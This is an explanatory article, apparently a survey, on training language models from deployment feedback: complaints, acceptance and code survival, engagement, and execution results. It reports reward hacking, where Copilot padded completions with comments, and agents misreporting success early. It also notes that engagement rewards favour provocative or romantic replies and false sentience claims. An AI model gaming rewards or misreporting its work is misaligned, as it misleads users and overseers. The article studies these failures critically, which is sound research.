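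All these runs have a known bias because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the data was not on-policy. Correcting for this exactly would require the probabilities those models gave to each token, which the logs don't contain. If ChatGPT opened with a long apology that Qwen would never write, training on the user's complaint would teach Qwen to avoid a mistake it doesn't make. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that the resulting error in the update is at most proportional to the distance between the partial answers in the logs and those the model would write itself. A company that trains on recent conversations with its own model would largely avoid the problem.

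The method also needs a model that can already interpret a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that this is why smaller or less thoroughly trained models gave weaker results. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which SDPO was applied to mathematics problems without any users. The score of a Qwen3-8B version not trained to follow instructions fell to zero within 20 training steps, while its answers kept getting longer. Even in more capable models, SDPO can suppress words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark where a model checks its own reasoning.

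### Turning complaints into rules

In UNO, the system Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) present in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, the model first rewrites each complaint as rules. If a user says that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores the social impact, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise real-world effects. The model then revises its answer to follow the rules, which yields a preference pair much like those of Jin and colleagues.

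UNO groups the pairs by how similar both their requests and their rules are, then trains a separate adapter for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing its original weights.

The choice of training depends on what Wang and colleagues call the cognitive gap. The model sees only the request and predicts which rules a good answer should follow. Another model measures how far these predictions are from the rules in the user's feedback. A small gap means that the user asked for something the model could have anticipated. With a large gap, the user may have taught the model something new or may have written nonsense, and the model can't tell which. Wang and colleagues express the risk with Bayes' theorem:

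$$P(\text{noise}\mid\text{small gap})=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P(\text{small gap}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{small gap}\mid\text{noise})}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of feedback that is good. If half of the feedback is good, and good feedback is nine times as likely as noise to show a small gap, then only 10% of the small-gap feedback is noise. If large gaps are equally common in good feedback and noise, half of the large-gap feedback is noise. The argument assumes that noise rarely matches what the model expects. A popular misconception would break that assumption, because the model may well expect it. The safest feedback by this measure is also the feedback from which the model has least to learn.

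For groups with a small gap, UNO trains an adapter with DPO to answer directly. A judge then compares the adapter's answers with the original model's on held-out requests, using the rules from those users' feedback, and the adapter must win more than 53% of the time. Groups that fail this test or had a large gap get a critic adapter instead. The critic learns to predict the user's complaint from the request and a draft, and the unchanged model uses that prediction to revise the draft. A bad critic can still lead to bad revisions, but it doesn't affect the first draft.

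Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, in which a simulated user comments on a model's answers and the trained model then answers new requests. Averaged over four kinds of task, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.3 to 66.9 and that of Microsoft's phi-4 from 60.6 to 63.6. Plain DPO on the same pairs lowered the scores to 63.0 and 56.0. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the rules in a searchable store and adding relevant ones to Qwen3-8B's prompt, but on the two kinds of task they tested, this scored below the untrained model.

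The test on held-out requests seems to matter more than the theory about gaps. Of the 12 groups that UNO formed for Qwen3-8B, six ended up with a critic, and only four of those had been identified in advance from the gap. Wang and colleagues found that the held-out test reliably caught unsuccessful adapters anyway, so measuring the gap mainly saved computing time. When they skipped the test and used the final adapter from each training run, scores on two kinds of task fell below the untrained model's.

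### Separating requirements from preferences

Li and colleagues sort feedback by how widely it should apply. Their system, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully satisfactory answer to that request must meet it, and a "Spec" if only some satisfactory answers would. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", and SLIFT does not train on it.

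"Keep the column names" is labeled Fix when it follows a request for the duplicate-rows script. Asking for a vegan recipe is labeled Spec if the user originally asked only for pasta, and "Now sort it by surname" is labeled Null. The model that assigns the labels sees the original request and the point the user raised later, but not the answer. It is instructed not to treat a user's later wish as evidence that the original request required it. A separate language model agreed with about 84% of the labels on feedback from real users.

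SLIFT then trains two adapters. The first changes the model's default behaviour and learns from Fixes alone, using a version of SDPO that penalises drift from the original model. The second reads the request and the finished answer, then either leaves the answer alone or proposes a small optional improvement for the first adapter to carry out. It learns from Specs, but its training examples include an improvement only when something in the request or the answer suggests that it applies. For example, a plain request for a pasta recipe doesn't suggest that the cook is vegan, so the second adapter should leave the recipe as it is.

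Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, on 15,000 real pieces of feedback from WildFB, another collection drawn from WildChat. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points in this feedback were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. They also ran the older methods on the same data:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Ministral3-14B, IFEval | Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
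|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Imitating rewrites | 81.8 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO on rewrites | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT, first adapter only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

All three older methods made both models worse. For DPO, this fits the earlier evidence, since Jin and colleagues had gained little from rewrites they hadn't filtered with a reward model, and these rewrites had not been filtered that way either. The SDPO result is harder to explain, because Kleine Buening and colleagues had improved the same Qwen3-8B even with randomly chosen conversations.

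Li and colleagues' experiment used fewer examples than the other one and trained an adapter instead of the model's own weights. Researchers who propose a new method also have little reason to spend time tuning the methods they compare it with. SDPO's gains on real conversations will remain uncertain until somebody runs both versions on the same logs. No other team has tested SLIFT's results yet.

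All of these methods look better with simulated feedback. A language model checked whether each piece of feedback was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks from MemoryBench, where it is simulated, but in only 50.4% of those from WildFB, where it comes from real users. SLIFT also improved Qwen3-8B more on MemoryBench, raising its average score from 49.2 to 55.9. On new requests from real users, the model's answers beat the logged ones 78.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% before SLIFT training.

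### Cost, comprehension and taste

| Method | What the model writes during training | Extra work when it answers | Protection against learning personal tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, with user summaries | A summary of each user and a new answer for each complaint | None, or reading a summary | Ties tastes to the summary |
| SDPO | Nothing | None | None |
| UNO | Rules and a new answer | Picks an adapter, and sometimes writes a critique and a second draft | Tests adapters on other users' complaints |
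| SLIFT | Labelled points, a default answer and sometimes brief advice | Checks each answer and sometimes revises it | Keeps optional wishes out of default behaviour |

Training with SDPO takes the least computation because it only processes existing text. In Li and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B, SLIFT needed the next least, and imitation and DPO needed more because the model has to write every revised answer in full. The systems that sort feedback need extra computation when answering. UNO takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the original model to answer. SLIFT's second adapter has to process every answer, though it changed fewer than one in five in every test.

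All of these methods fail if the model misunderstands the complaint, but the mistake is easier to catch in some than in others. Suppose a model takes "Great, now none of my columns have names" as praise. A rewriting system would produce a revision that still lacks the header, and a person or a reward model could reject it. UNO would omit a rule or write a wrong one, and a person could read the rules to check them. SDPO would turn the misreading directly into hundreds of small changes in probability, with no text to inspect. SDPO is therefore best suited to capable models, and current ones understand complaints far better than the models in these experiments, which had 4 to 14 billion weights.

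A model can apply a user's complaint too broadly even when it understands the complaint perfectly. *RLVF* (2024), an early study of this problem, found that models trained on a piece of verbal feedback also applied it to requests where it was irrelevant. Training on requests both inside and outside the feedback's scope greatly reduced the problem, though the models then followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

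SLIFT offers some newer evidence. When Li and colleagues trained its second adapter only on answers that needed a change, so that it never learned to leave an answer unchanged, the IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 69.7 to 57.6 for Ministral3-14B. Including optional wishes in the default behaviour was less clearly harmful. Compared with discarding them, it lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 47.0 to 44.6 but raised Ministral3-14B's from 64.3 to 64.6. However, a benchmark average can hide this kind of harm, because following a widely shared wish will raise the judge's scores on most questions and annoy only the users who wanted something else.

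SDPO is the most exposed to this risk, and its speed makes the risk greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for a single simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge with the same tastes preferred the new model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Fast adaptation is useful in a personal assistant, but in a shared model a small group of persistent users might change everyone's answers just as quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO alone cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

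An assistant that serves one person still has to distinguish lasting preferences from one-time requests. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* that self-distillation on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their system keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. It revises the list as evidence comes in and includes it in the model's input during self-distillation. When the system also used a running summary of the conversations, it beat plain self-distillation in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. A person can read the list and spot a wrong guess, but deleting the entry might not remove the learned behavior, because training has also changed the model's weights.

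## What users do with an answer: accepting, editing, keeping and coming back

Users also leave feedback without writing anything. They may accept a suggestion, edit it, delete it or build on it, and they may or may not come back the next day. Software can count these actions without interpreting a message, and they are far more common than ratings. But people do these things for many reasons, only some of which concern the quality of the answer.

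### A reward for knowing when to stay silent

Autocomplete produces the most feedback of this kind. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor in Cursor's editor. It predicts the next edit and, if its confidence is high enough, shows a suggestion that the user can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

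An unwanted suggestion interrupts the user's work, and sometimes nobody could guess what the user will do next. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. To illustrate their approach, Jackson and colleagues use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

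This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will stay silent below that level. For any other threshold $\tau$, a developer can set the rewards to $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$, which gives

$$(1-\tau)p-\tau(1-p)=p-\tau.$$

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted and the threshold is 25%, showing it yields an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. If the threshold is 50%, the average reward is -0.10, so the model should not show it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions, so a developer can derive it from estimates of how much an accepted suggestion helps and an unwanted one hinders. For example, if an accepted suggestion saves three seconds and an unwanted one wastes one second, the break-even point is 25%.

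The model never has to output $p$, because the rewards set the threshold. But when the model makes no suggestion, nobody learns whether the user would have accepted one, so it has to keep showing some uncertain suggestions. The training also needs on-policy data, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

The simple reward favours easy suggestions. Completing a variable name with a 90% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.65, while suggesting a ten-line function with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, even if the function would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the size of the suggestion.

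### What a higher acceptance rate can mean

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

Showing fewer suggestions could by itself explain almost all of this increase. If the old model had withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27% even if the remaining suggestions were no better. No real model predicts rejections that well, so the new suggestions were probably better too. The two figures don't show how much better they were, how long they were, or whether the accepted code worked.

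The same calculation applies to GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant. GitHub's post on Copilot's next edit suggestions, which resemble Cursor Tab, gives A/B test results for three releases. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported changes, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Number accepted | Largest rise in acceptance rate from silence alone |
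|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, new model | −21% | +28% | +1% | +27% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | None |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change | +23% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% | +32% |

The April release has the clearest evidence of better suggestions, because it showed more of them and users still accepted a larger share. Users also hid suggestions 17.5% less often. Although all the reported measures of behaviour had improved, developers then told GitHub that they were seeing too many suggestions, a problem those measures had not shown. The May release made the model less eager.

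### How Copilot has used acceptance

According to Jackson and colleagues, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot used a separate small model to decide whether to show a suggestion. Its 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted acceptance. A filter like this can only hide bad suggestions, whereas Cursor's training also changes what the model suggests.

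GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that users accept and don't later delete. A newer model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

A richer reward did not prevent reward hacking. GitHub trained the newer model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and an early version learned to write longer completions padded with comments. GitHub then added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

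GitHub describes using acceptance of its next edit suggestions mainly to choose between finished models. It first trained on pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. These show the finished change but not the edits that led to it, and they contain almost no examples where the right decision was to do nothing. The resulting model was too cautious. GitHub got better results by recording volunteers as they edited code, and later by having a large language model grade the suggestions.

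Training directly on acceptance is difficult without a large product. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. The editor would record a rejection if the user made another edit or didn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a user who stopped to think would count as rejecting the suggestion. The team had too few real users, so it used an LLM judge to score the completions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a model about 20 times larger scored 6.5. This shows that the training software works, but not that programmers would accept more suggestions.

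### Tracing which lines survive

Users can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and delete the code a minute later, so Cursor also checks whether the code stays. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines the "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's project after fixed intervals. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands itself, and the harness is the software around it. Cursor uses the Keep Rate in A/B tests of the harness, together with a language model that reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction.

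Heule and Katz give no figures for the Keep Rate, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection with comparable data. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user prompts. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the commits (sets of changes saved to a project's history) that followed.

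To find out who wrote each line, Baumann and colleagues start with the files as they were before the session. They replay the agent's edits in order and compare each file before and after every edit. Any new line gets a tag that marks it as the agent's. Finally, they check which tagged lines appear in the commit. They calculate two rates:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}},\qquad
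\text{survival}=\frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines left when it finished}}.$$

Unlike survival, efficiency counts lines the agent later replaced. Suppose the first duplicate-rows script had ten lines and the agent replaced four of them after the crash, so it wrote 14 lines and left ten. If the user commits all ten, survival is 100%, but efficiency is 71% because the agent fixed its own crash. Neither rate reflects the lost header, because the user repaired the script by adding a line, not by removing one.

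Across SWE-chat, efficiency was 59.4% and survival was 65.4%. Users deleted 29.8% of the agent's lines before committing, and the agent itself overwrote 8.1%. The researchers examined 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had reappeared elsewhere in another form, and 92 had left no trace in the commit.

Efficiency was 44.3% in the first release of the data, five months earlier. Coding agents may have improved since then, but the increase doesn't measure their progress, because the collection also more than tripled in size and the share of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

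The 589 participants volunteered to publish their sessions, and most are early adopters working on public projects. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. The data include no company code. They also leave out many failures, because a session whose output the user abandons never reaches a commit. If such sessions contained a fifth of all agent-written code, the true efficiency would be about 48%.

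### Complaints that leave no mark on the code

SWE-chat also records what users wrote. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work in 50.2% of turns. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, but also cases where users simply changed their minds. The figure is approximate because a small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

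The complaints often concern something other than the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, including those in the first release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. Faulty code accounted for only 18%. (A case could have more than one label.)

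A user may therefore keep every line and still have good reason to complain. Developers also discard output or fix it by hand without saying so, and Tang and colleagues could not count those cases. Edits and messages reveal different failures, so anyone who uses only one of them will miss many.

### Is kept code good code?

If survival measured quality, code that users kept more often would also be better. SWE-chat provides a rough test. In 41% of sessions, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Efficiency was 65.0% in these sessions and 55.9% in sessions where the agent and the user both wrote lines.

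To compare security, they ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the user wrote all of it. The vibe-coded rate was about 3.8 times the human-written rate, although users had kept more of the agent's work when vibe coding.

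The simplest explanation is that vibe coders check less. Baumann and colleagues mention this possibility but also note that the agent's work may have more closely matched what these users wanted. Users pushed back about equally often in all types of session, so vibe coders were not passive. But frequent pushback doesn't show that they checked the work thoroughly, since someone can complain many times about a misplaced button without ever looking at how the program handles file names.

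Differences in the work could also contribute. A third of the warnings concerned automated build scripts that refer to outside code by a label its owner can later point at something else. Another 13% concerned unsafe file paths in JavaScript. People who set up new web applications will trigger more of these warnings than people who correct a formula, whoever writes the code.

Commit length also matters. The overall rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, very close to the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits must have made up only a few percent of all the lines, and some human-only commits must have been very large. If those large commits contained imported or automatically generated files, the added lines would have lowered the human rate without reflecting careful programming.

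The definition of vibe coding slightly raises its efficiency, because a session moves into the mixed group when the user replaces the agent's lines with new ones. These replacements account for only about one of the nine percentage points between the groups. Most of the gap comes from vibe coders deleting less and from agents rewriting less of their own work.

These explanations make the size of the security gap uncertain, but the fact that users kept code still doesn't show that it was good. Vibe coders committed code with security warnings, and a reward based on survival would count those lines as successes. A better test would check whether users deleted more of the lines with warnings than of those without, within the same session.

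In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used automatic checkers to follow individual faults in 302,600 commits that carried the mark of an AI tool. They found that 22.7% of the faults those commits introduced were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 22.8% for faults more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. This suggests that developers tend to remove faults early or not at all, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways.

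Most of these faults were minor, such as unused variables. But the AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues didn't track fault-free lines in the same way, so we don't know whether faulty code disappears faster than sound code.

### Waiting longer

A developer could wait months before counting code as kept, so that problems have time to appear, but code that nobody touches survives whether or not it is good. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of merged code in 215 open-source projects, found that a file's size and recent history predicted changes better than the code itself did. It also found that programmers did not modify agent-written code sooner than human-written code.

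Other studies disagree, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that the result often depends on the method. They analysed code from the same number of projects in 88 ways, for example by counting lines or pull requests. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every analysis. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers modifying its code sooner. After the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only three comparisons still showed this, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

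The same problem would affect a reward based on whether code survives. If a company drops a feature, it may delete 1,000 lines in one commit. A system that scores every line separately would record 1,000 failures, although the company made only one decision, which may have had nothing to do with the code's quality.

When developers deliberately revert a change, something has usually gone wrong, so reverts are easier to interpret. They are more useful for detecting failures than for measuring success. Cursor describes a study in which organisations merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the editor's default, compared with organisations that did not use Cursor. The share they later reverted did not change significantly. This suggests that obvious failures did not become more common, but developers rarely revert faults they haven't noticed.

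### Keeping the conversation going

In chatbot conversations there is no code to keep, so researchers have looked at whether users continue talking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labelled 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's early public chatbot, by what the user did next. Depending on the experiment, a message counted as good if the user replied at all, wrote at least a certain number of words, or replied with positive sentiment or joy.

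They then trained a classifier to predict each label from the conversation so far. The chatbot wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score, so the chatbot's weights did not change. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits.

| Signal used to choose replies | Wins minus losses, in percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
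|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues found that choosing replies likely to keep users talking made their chatbot more provocative but no better. This signal counts the chatbot's last reply in every conversation as a failure, even when the user left for an unrelated reason. Long responses from users were a better guide overall, but angry users write them too. Favoring replies likely to draw a joyful response halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers caution that a chatbot trained this way might avoid serious subjects.

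More recent evidence shows why conversation length is a dangerous target. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines long and often intense exchanges with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, but a system rewarded for length could learn to produce such messages.

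*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) proposes rewarding the user's reaction at the end of a conversation instead, measured against the conversation's purpose. In emotional support, for instance, whether people express their feelings and recognise their problem matters more than how long they talk. The developer must know what each conversation is for, which is simple in a specialised service but much harder in a general assistant.

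### Coming back

Companies care more about whether users return. Nie and colleagues measured engagement with Meta's AI characters in two ways during week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" is the share of intervals in the test period when a user was active, averaged across users. If the intervals are days, someone active on three of the seven days scores 0.43. "Depth" is the average amount of activity among users who were active at least once.

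Each measure corrects a weakness in the other. If half the users send two messages a week and the other half send 20, depth is the average, 11. If the new model drove away everyone in the first group, depth would rise to 20 even though nobody was writing more, but breadth would fall, showing that users had left.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Random assignment of users makes this good evidence that the new versions caused the increase. It is weaker evidence that the conversations got better, because adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% by itself. A one-week test is also too short to show whether heavier use is good for people.

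Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a question-answering system for sports data that is designed to improve itself. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October 2026 as for an earlier version in July. The system may have improved, but the sports calendar is also very different in October. An A/B test of the two versions in the same month would have separated these effects.

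Retention is hard to use as a training reward even when it is measured correctly. A user may receive 40 answers in a week and then either return or not, so the developer has only one result for all 40 answers. Nie and colleagues therefore use engagement to judge finished versions of the model, and train mainly on annotators' preferences. They use their prediction of whether a user will write again only to help rank candidate answers, as they do with the predicted thumbs-up.

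The meaning of a return visit also depends on the product. Someone who enjoys talking to a fictional character will probably come back, while the user with the customer list may need to remove duplicate rows only once. If she returns the next day, it could be because the script worked and she has another task, or because the column names are missing again.

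## Results of running code and calling tools

Execution signals are easier to interpret than a user's return visit, because a Python program either stops with an error or runs to the end. Coding agents also often produce dozens of these signals in one session, though they cover only what a computer can check.

Researchers rely on the results of running code and calling tools far more than on feedback from people. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 methods by which coding agents learn from experience. Ninety-nine used results such as passed tests or successful builds, and 55 used error messages and other diagnostics. Only five used developers' judgements, such as review comments and edits.

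### What each result shows

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | The program reached the end or stopped with an error | Whether the output is what the user wanted |
| Error trace | Where the failure appeared | Where the cause lies |
| Test verdict | The code met or failed the conditions in the test | Anything the test doesn't check, and whether the test is right |
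| Lint output (warnings from a program that inspects code without running it) | The code contains or lacks certain known mistakes | Whether the code does the right job |
| Changed screen | A click or keystroke had a visible effect | Whether it was the intended effect, and what changed out of sight |
| Merged pull request | Somebody with authority accepted the change | How carefully they checked it |
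| Rejected pull request | The project did not take the change | Whether the code was bad or the plan had changed |

Error traces are the most informative of these, but they can point to the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues note that a function may crash because of an earlier change elsewhere, and a failed import may mean the machine lacks a package. They also warn against confusing a failed test with one that never ran. If the machine runs out of memory before the test starts, a reward of 0 penalises the model for a problem with the machine.

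### The user's machine and the sandbox

When the assistant runs its script on the user's own computer, the result reflects her real file and her version of Python. But the assistant can't try four versions of the script to see which is best. The user won't wait, and if one version overwrites the customer list, the next starts from a damaged file.

Developers therefore do most of this training in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a working environment. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that are complete virtual machines, each able to run a browser as well as code. The system can save a machine's files and memory at any moment and copy them. The model tries each request several times, using the same tools as in the product, connected to a duplicate of Cursor's servers. Some differences from the product are deliberate, such as stricter checks on tool calls.

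The way people ask for things is harder to reproduce. Cursor built a benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, in which the median request had 390 characters and led to 181 changed lines. The public benchmarks it used for comparison had descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and changes of only 7 to 10 lines. A model trained on long, exact descriptions gets little practice in working out what a short one means.

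### One attempt instead of four

A sandbox allows the comparison described earlier, in which four scripts scored 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 0.25 gave +0.75 for the first script and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method of this type, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.43 here, to give +1.73 and −0.58.

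Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If all four attempts are correct but one loses 0.01 for being slow, the standard deviation is only 0.0043, and the slow attempt gets a value of −1.73. An attempt that failed while the other three succeeded would get the same value. Cursor leaves the division out for this reason.

A model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all four attempts will fail in 81% of groups, and every attempt in those groups counts as 0. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent whose training discards groups with too few or too many successes. The training sometimes reuses earlier successful attempts at the same task, but limits how much they can contribute to an update.

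A live task is a group of one. Its mean is its own score, so the comparison always gives 0. Training needs a different baseline $b$ to subtract from the reward:

$$A=r-b(x).$$

Any baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, but a good one makes the update much less noisy. The ideal baseline is the model's true average score on that request.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate of this average for each prompt:

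$$\hat v_{\text{new}}=\hat v_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(r-\hat v_{\text{old}}).$$

If the old estimate is 0.25 and the new attempt succeeds, the attempt counts as +0.75. With $\eta=0.1$, the estimate rises to 0.325. The method increases $\eta$ when the model has changed a lot since it last saw the prompt, so old results count less. It also rescales the values across the whole batch of prompts rather than within each group.

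Xu and Ding's method scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. In a simulation of agent tasks with very uneven running times, training was more than four times as fast because no attempt had to wait for the rest of its group. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) uses the same estimate in a stage of training that keeps only one piece of work per problem. However, the method needs repeated prompts, and live requests seldom repeat word for word, so a developer would have to pool similar requests and accept a rougher estimate.

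Another substitute is a second model, called a value function, which can predict the average score from the request, even if the request is new. But Xu and Ding point out that it is usually as large as the model in training and notoriously unstable to train. Subtracting the mean score of the whole batch is simpler, but then success on an easy task earns as much credit as success on a hard one.

Another possibility is to compare each step with the other steps in the same attempt, as the phone agent's training does in addition to comparing whole attempts. This would work even for a task tried only once, but some steps of a hopeless attempt will still score above that attempt's average.

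### Learning to use an error message

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an influential early experiment, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on programming contest problems entirely in sandboxes. The model wrote a program, and the software ran it on a few public tests. If any failed, the model received the results and tried again, up to three attempts in all. At the end, the reward was 1 if the program passed every public and private test and −1 otherwise. A reply without valid code received a penalty of 0.2. The private tests were necessary because a model given the expected outputs can copy them into its next program.

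Training raised the share of problems that the 70-billion-parameter model solved from 27.5% to 40.1%. Before training, the models gained almost nothing from seeing test results. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of problems with three independent attempts and 10.5% when it could see the results between attempts. After training, the larger model solved 30.3% with independent attempts and 40.1% with feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the test results with those from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less reliably, so they had learned to use the content of the results and not just to try something different.

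The team trained a value function as a baseline alongside the model. The reward is the more serious obstacle to copying this method in a live product, because requests to a coding assistant usually lack the exact specification and private tests that come with a contest problem.

### A vote and a hint for each step

In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge instead. The user's software sends each request to a server that runs the model, and the next request includes whatever happened in between, such as a command's output or the user's reply. The judge reads the model's step and its result, then votes +1, 0 or −1. The system can collect several votes and take the majority. If the result contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a short hint. For example, if the user replies "it dropped the header", the judge might vote −1 and write "keep the first line".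 The judge and the training run separately from the model that answers, so users don't have to wait for either.

The system uses the hint for a variant of the self-distillation described earlier, in a single loss that also includes the vote. For the token at position $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=w_{\text{vote}}\,\ell(r,\rho_i)+w_{\text{hint}}\sum_{v\in S_i}\ell(A_v,\rho_v),$$

$$\ell(A,\rho)=\max\big(-A\rho,\;-A\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\big).$$

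Here $r$ is the vote, and $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. $S_i$ contains the model's four most likely tokens at that position. $A_v$ measures how much the hint raised or lowered the log-probability of token $v$, with extreme values capped and more likely tokens weighted more heavily. Both weights $w$ are 1, and the second term disappears when there is no hint.

Training lowers the loss. After a vote of −1, the first term starts at 1 and falls to 0.9 if the token becomes 10% less likely. At 0.8, the clip function removes the incentive to lower the probability further, so one bad vote can't reduce a token's probability to zero.

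Because each live request has only one answer, the vote serves directly as the advantage, with a fixed baseline of 0. If the judge gives nearly every answer a positive vote, training will make nearly every answer more likely, including those that were worse than usual.

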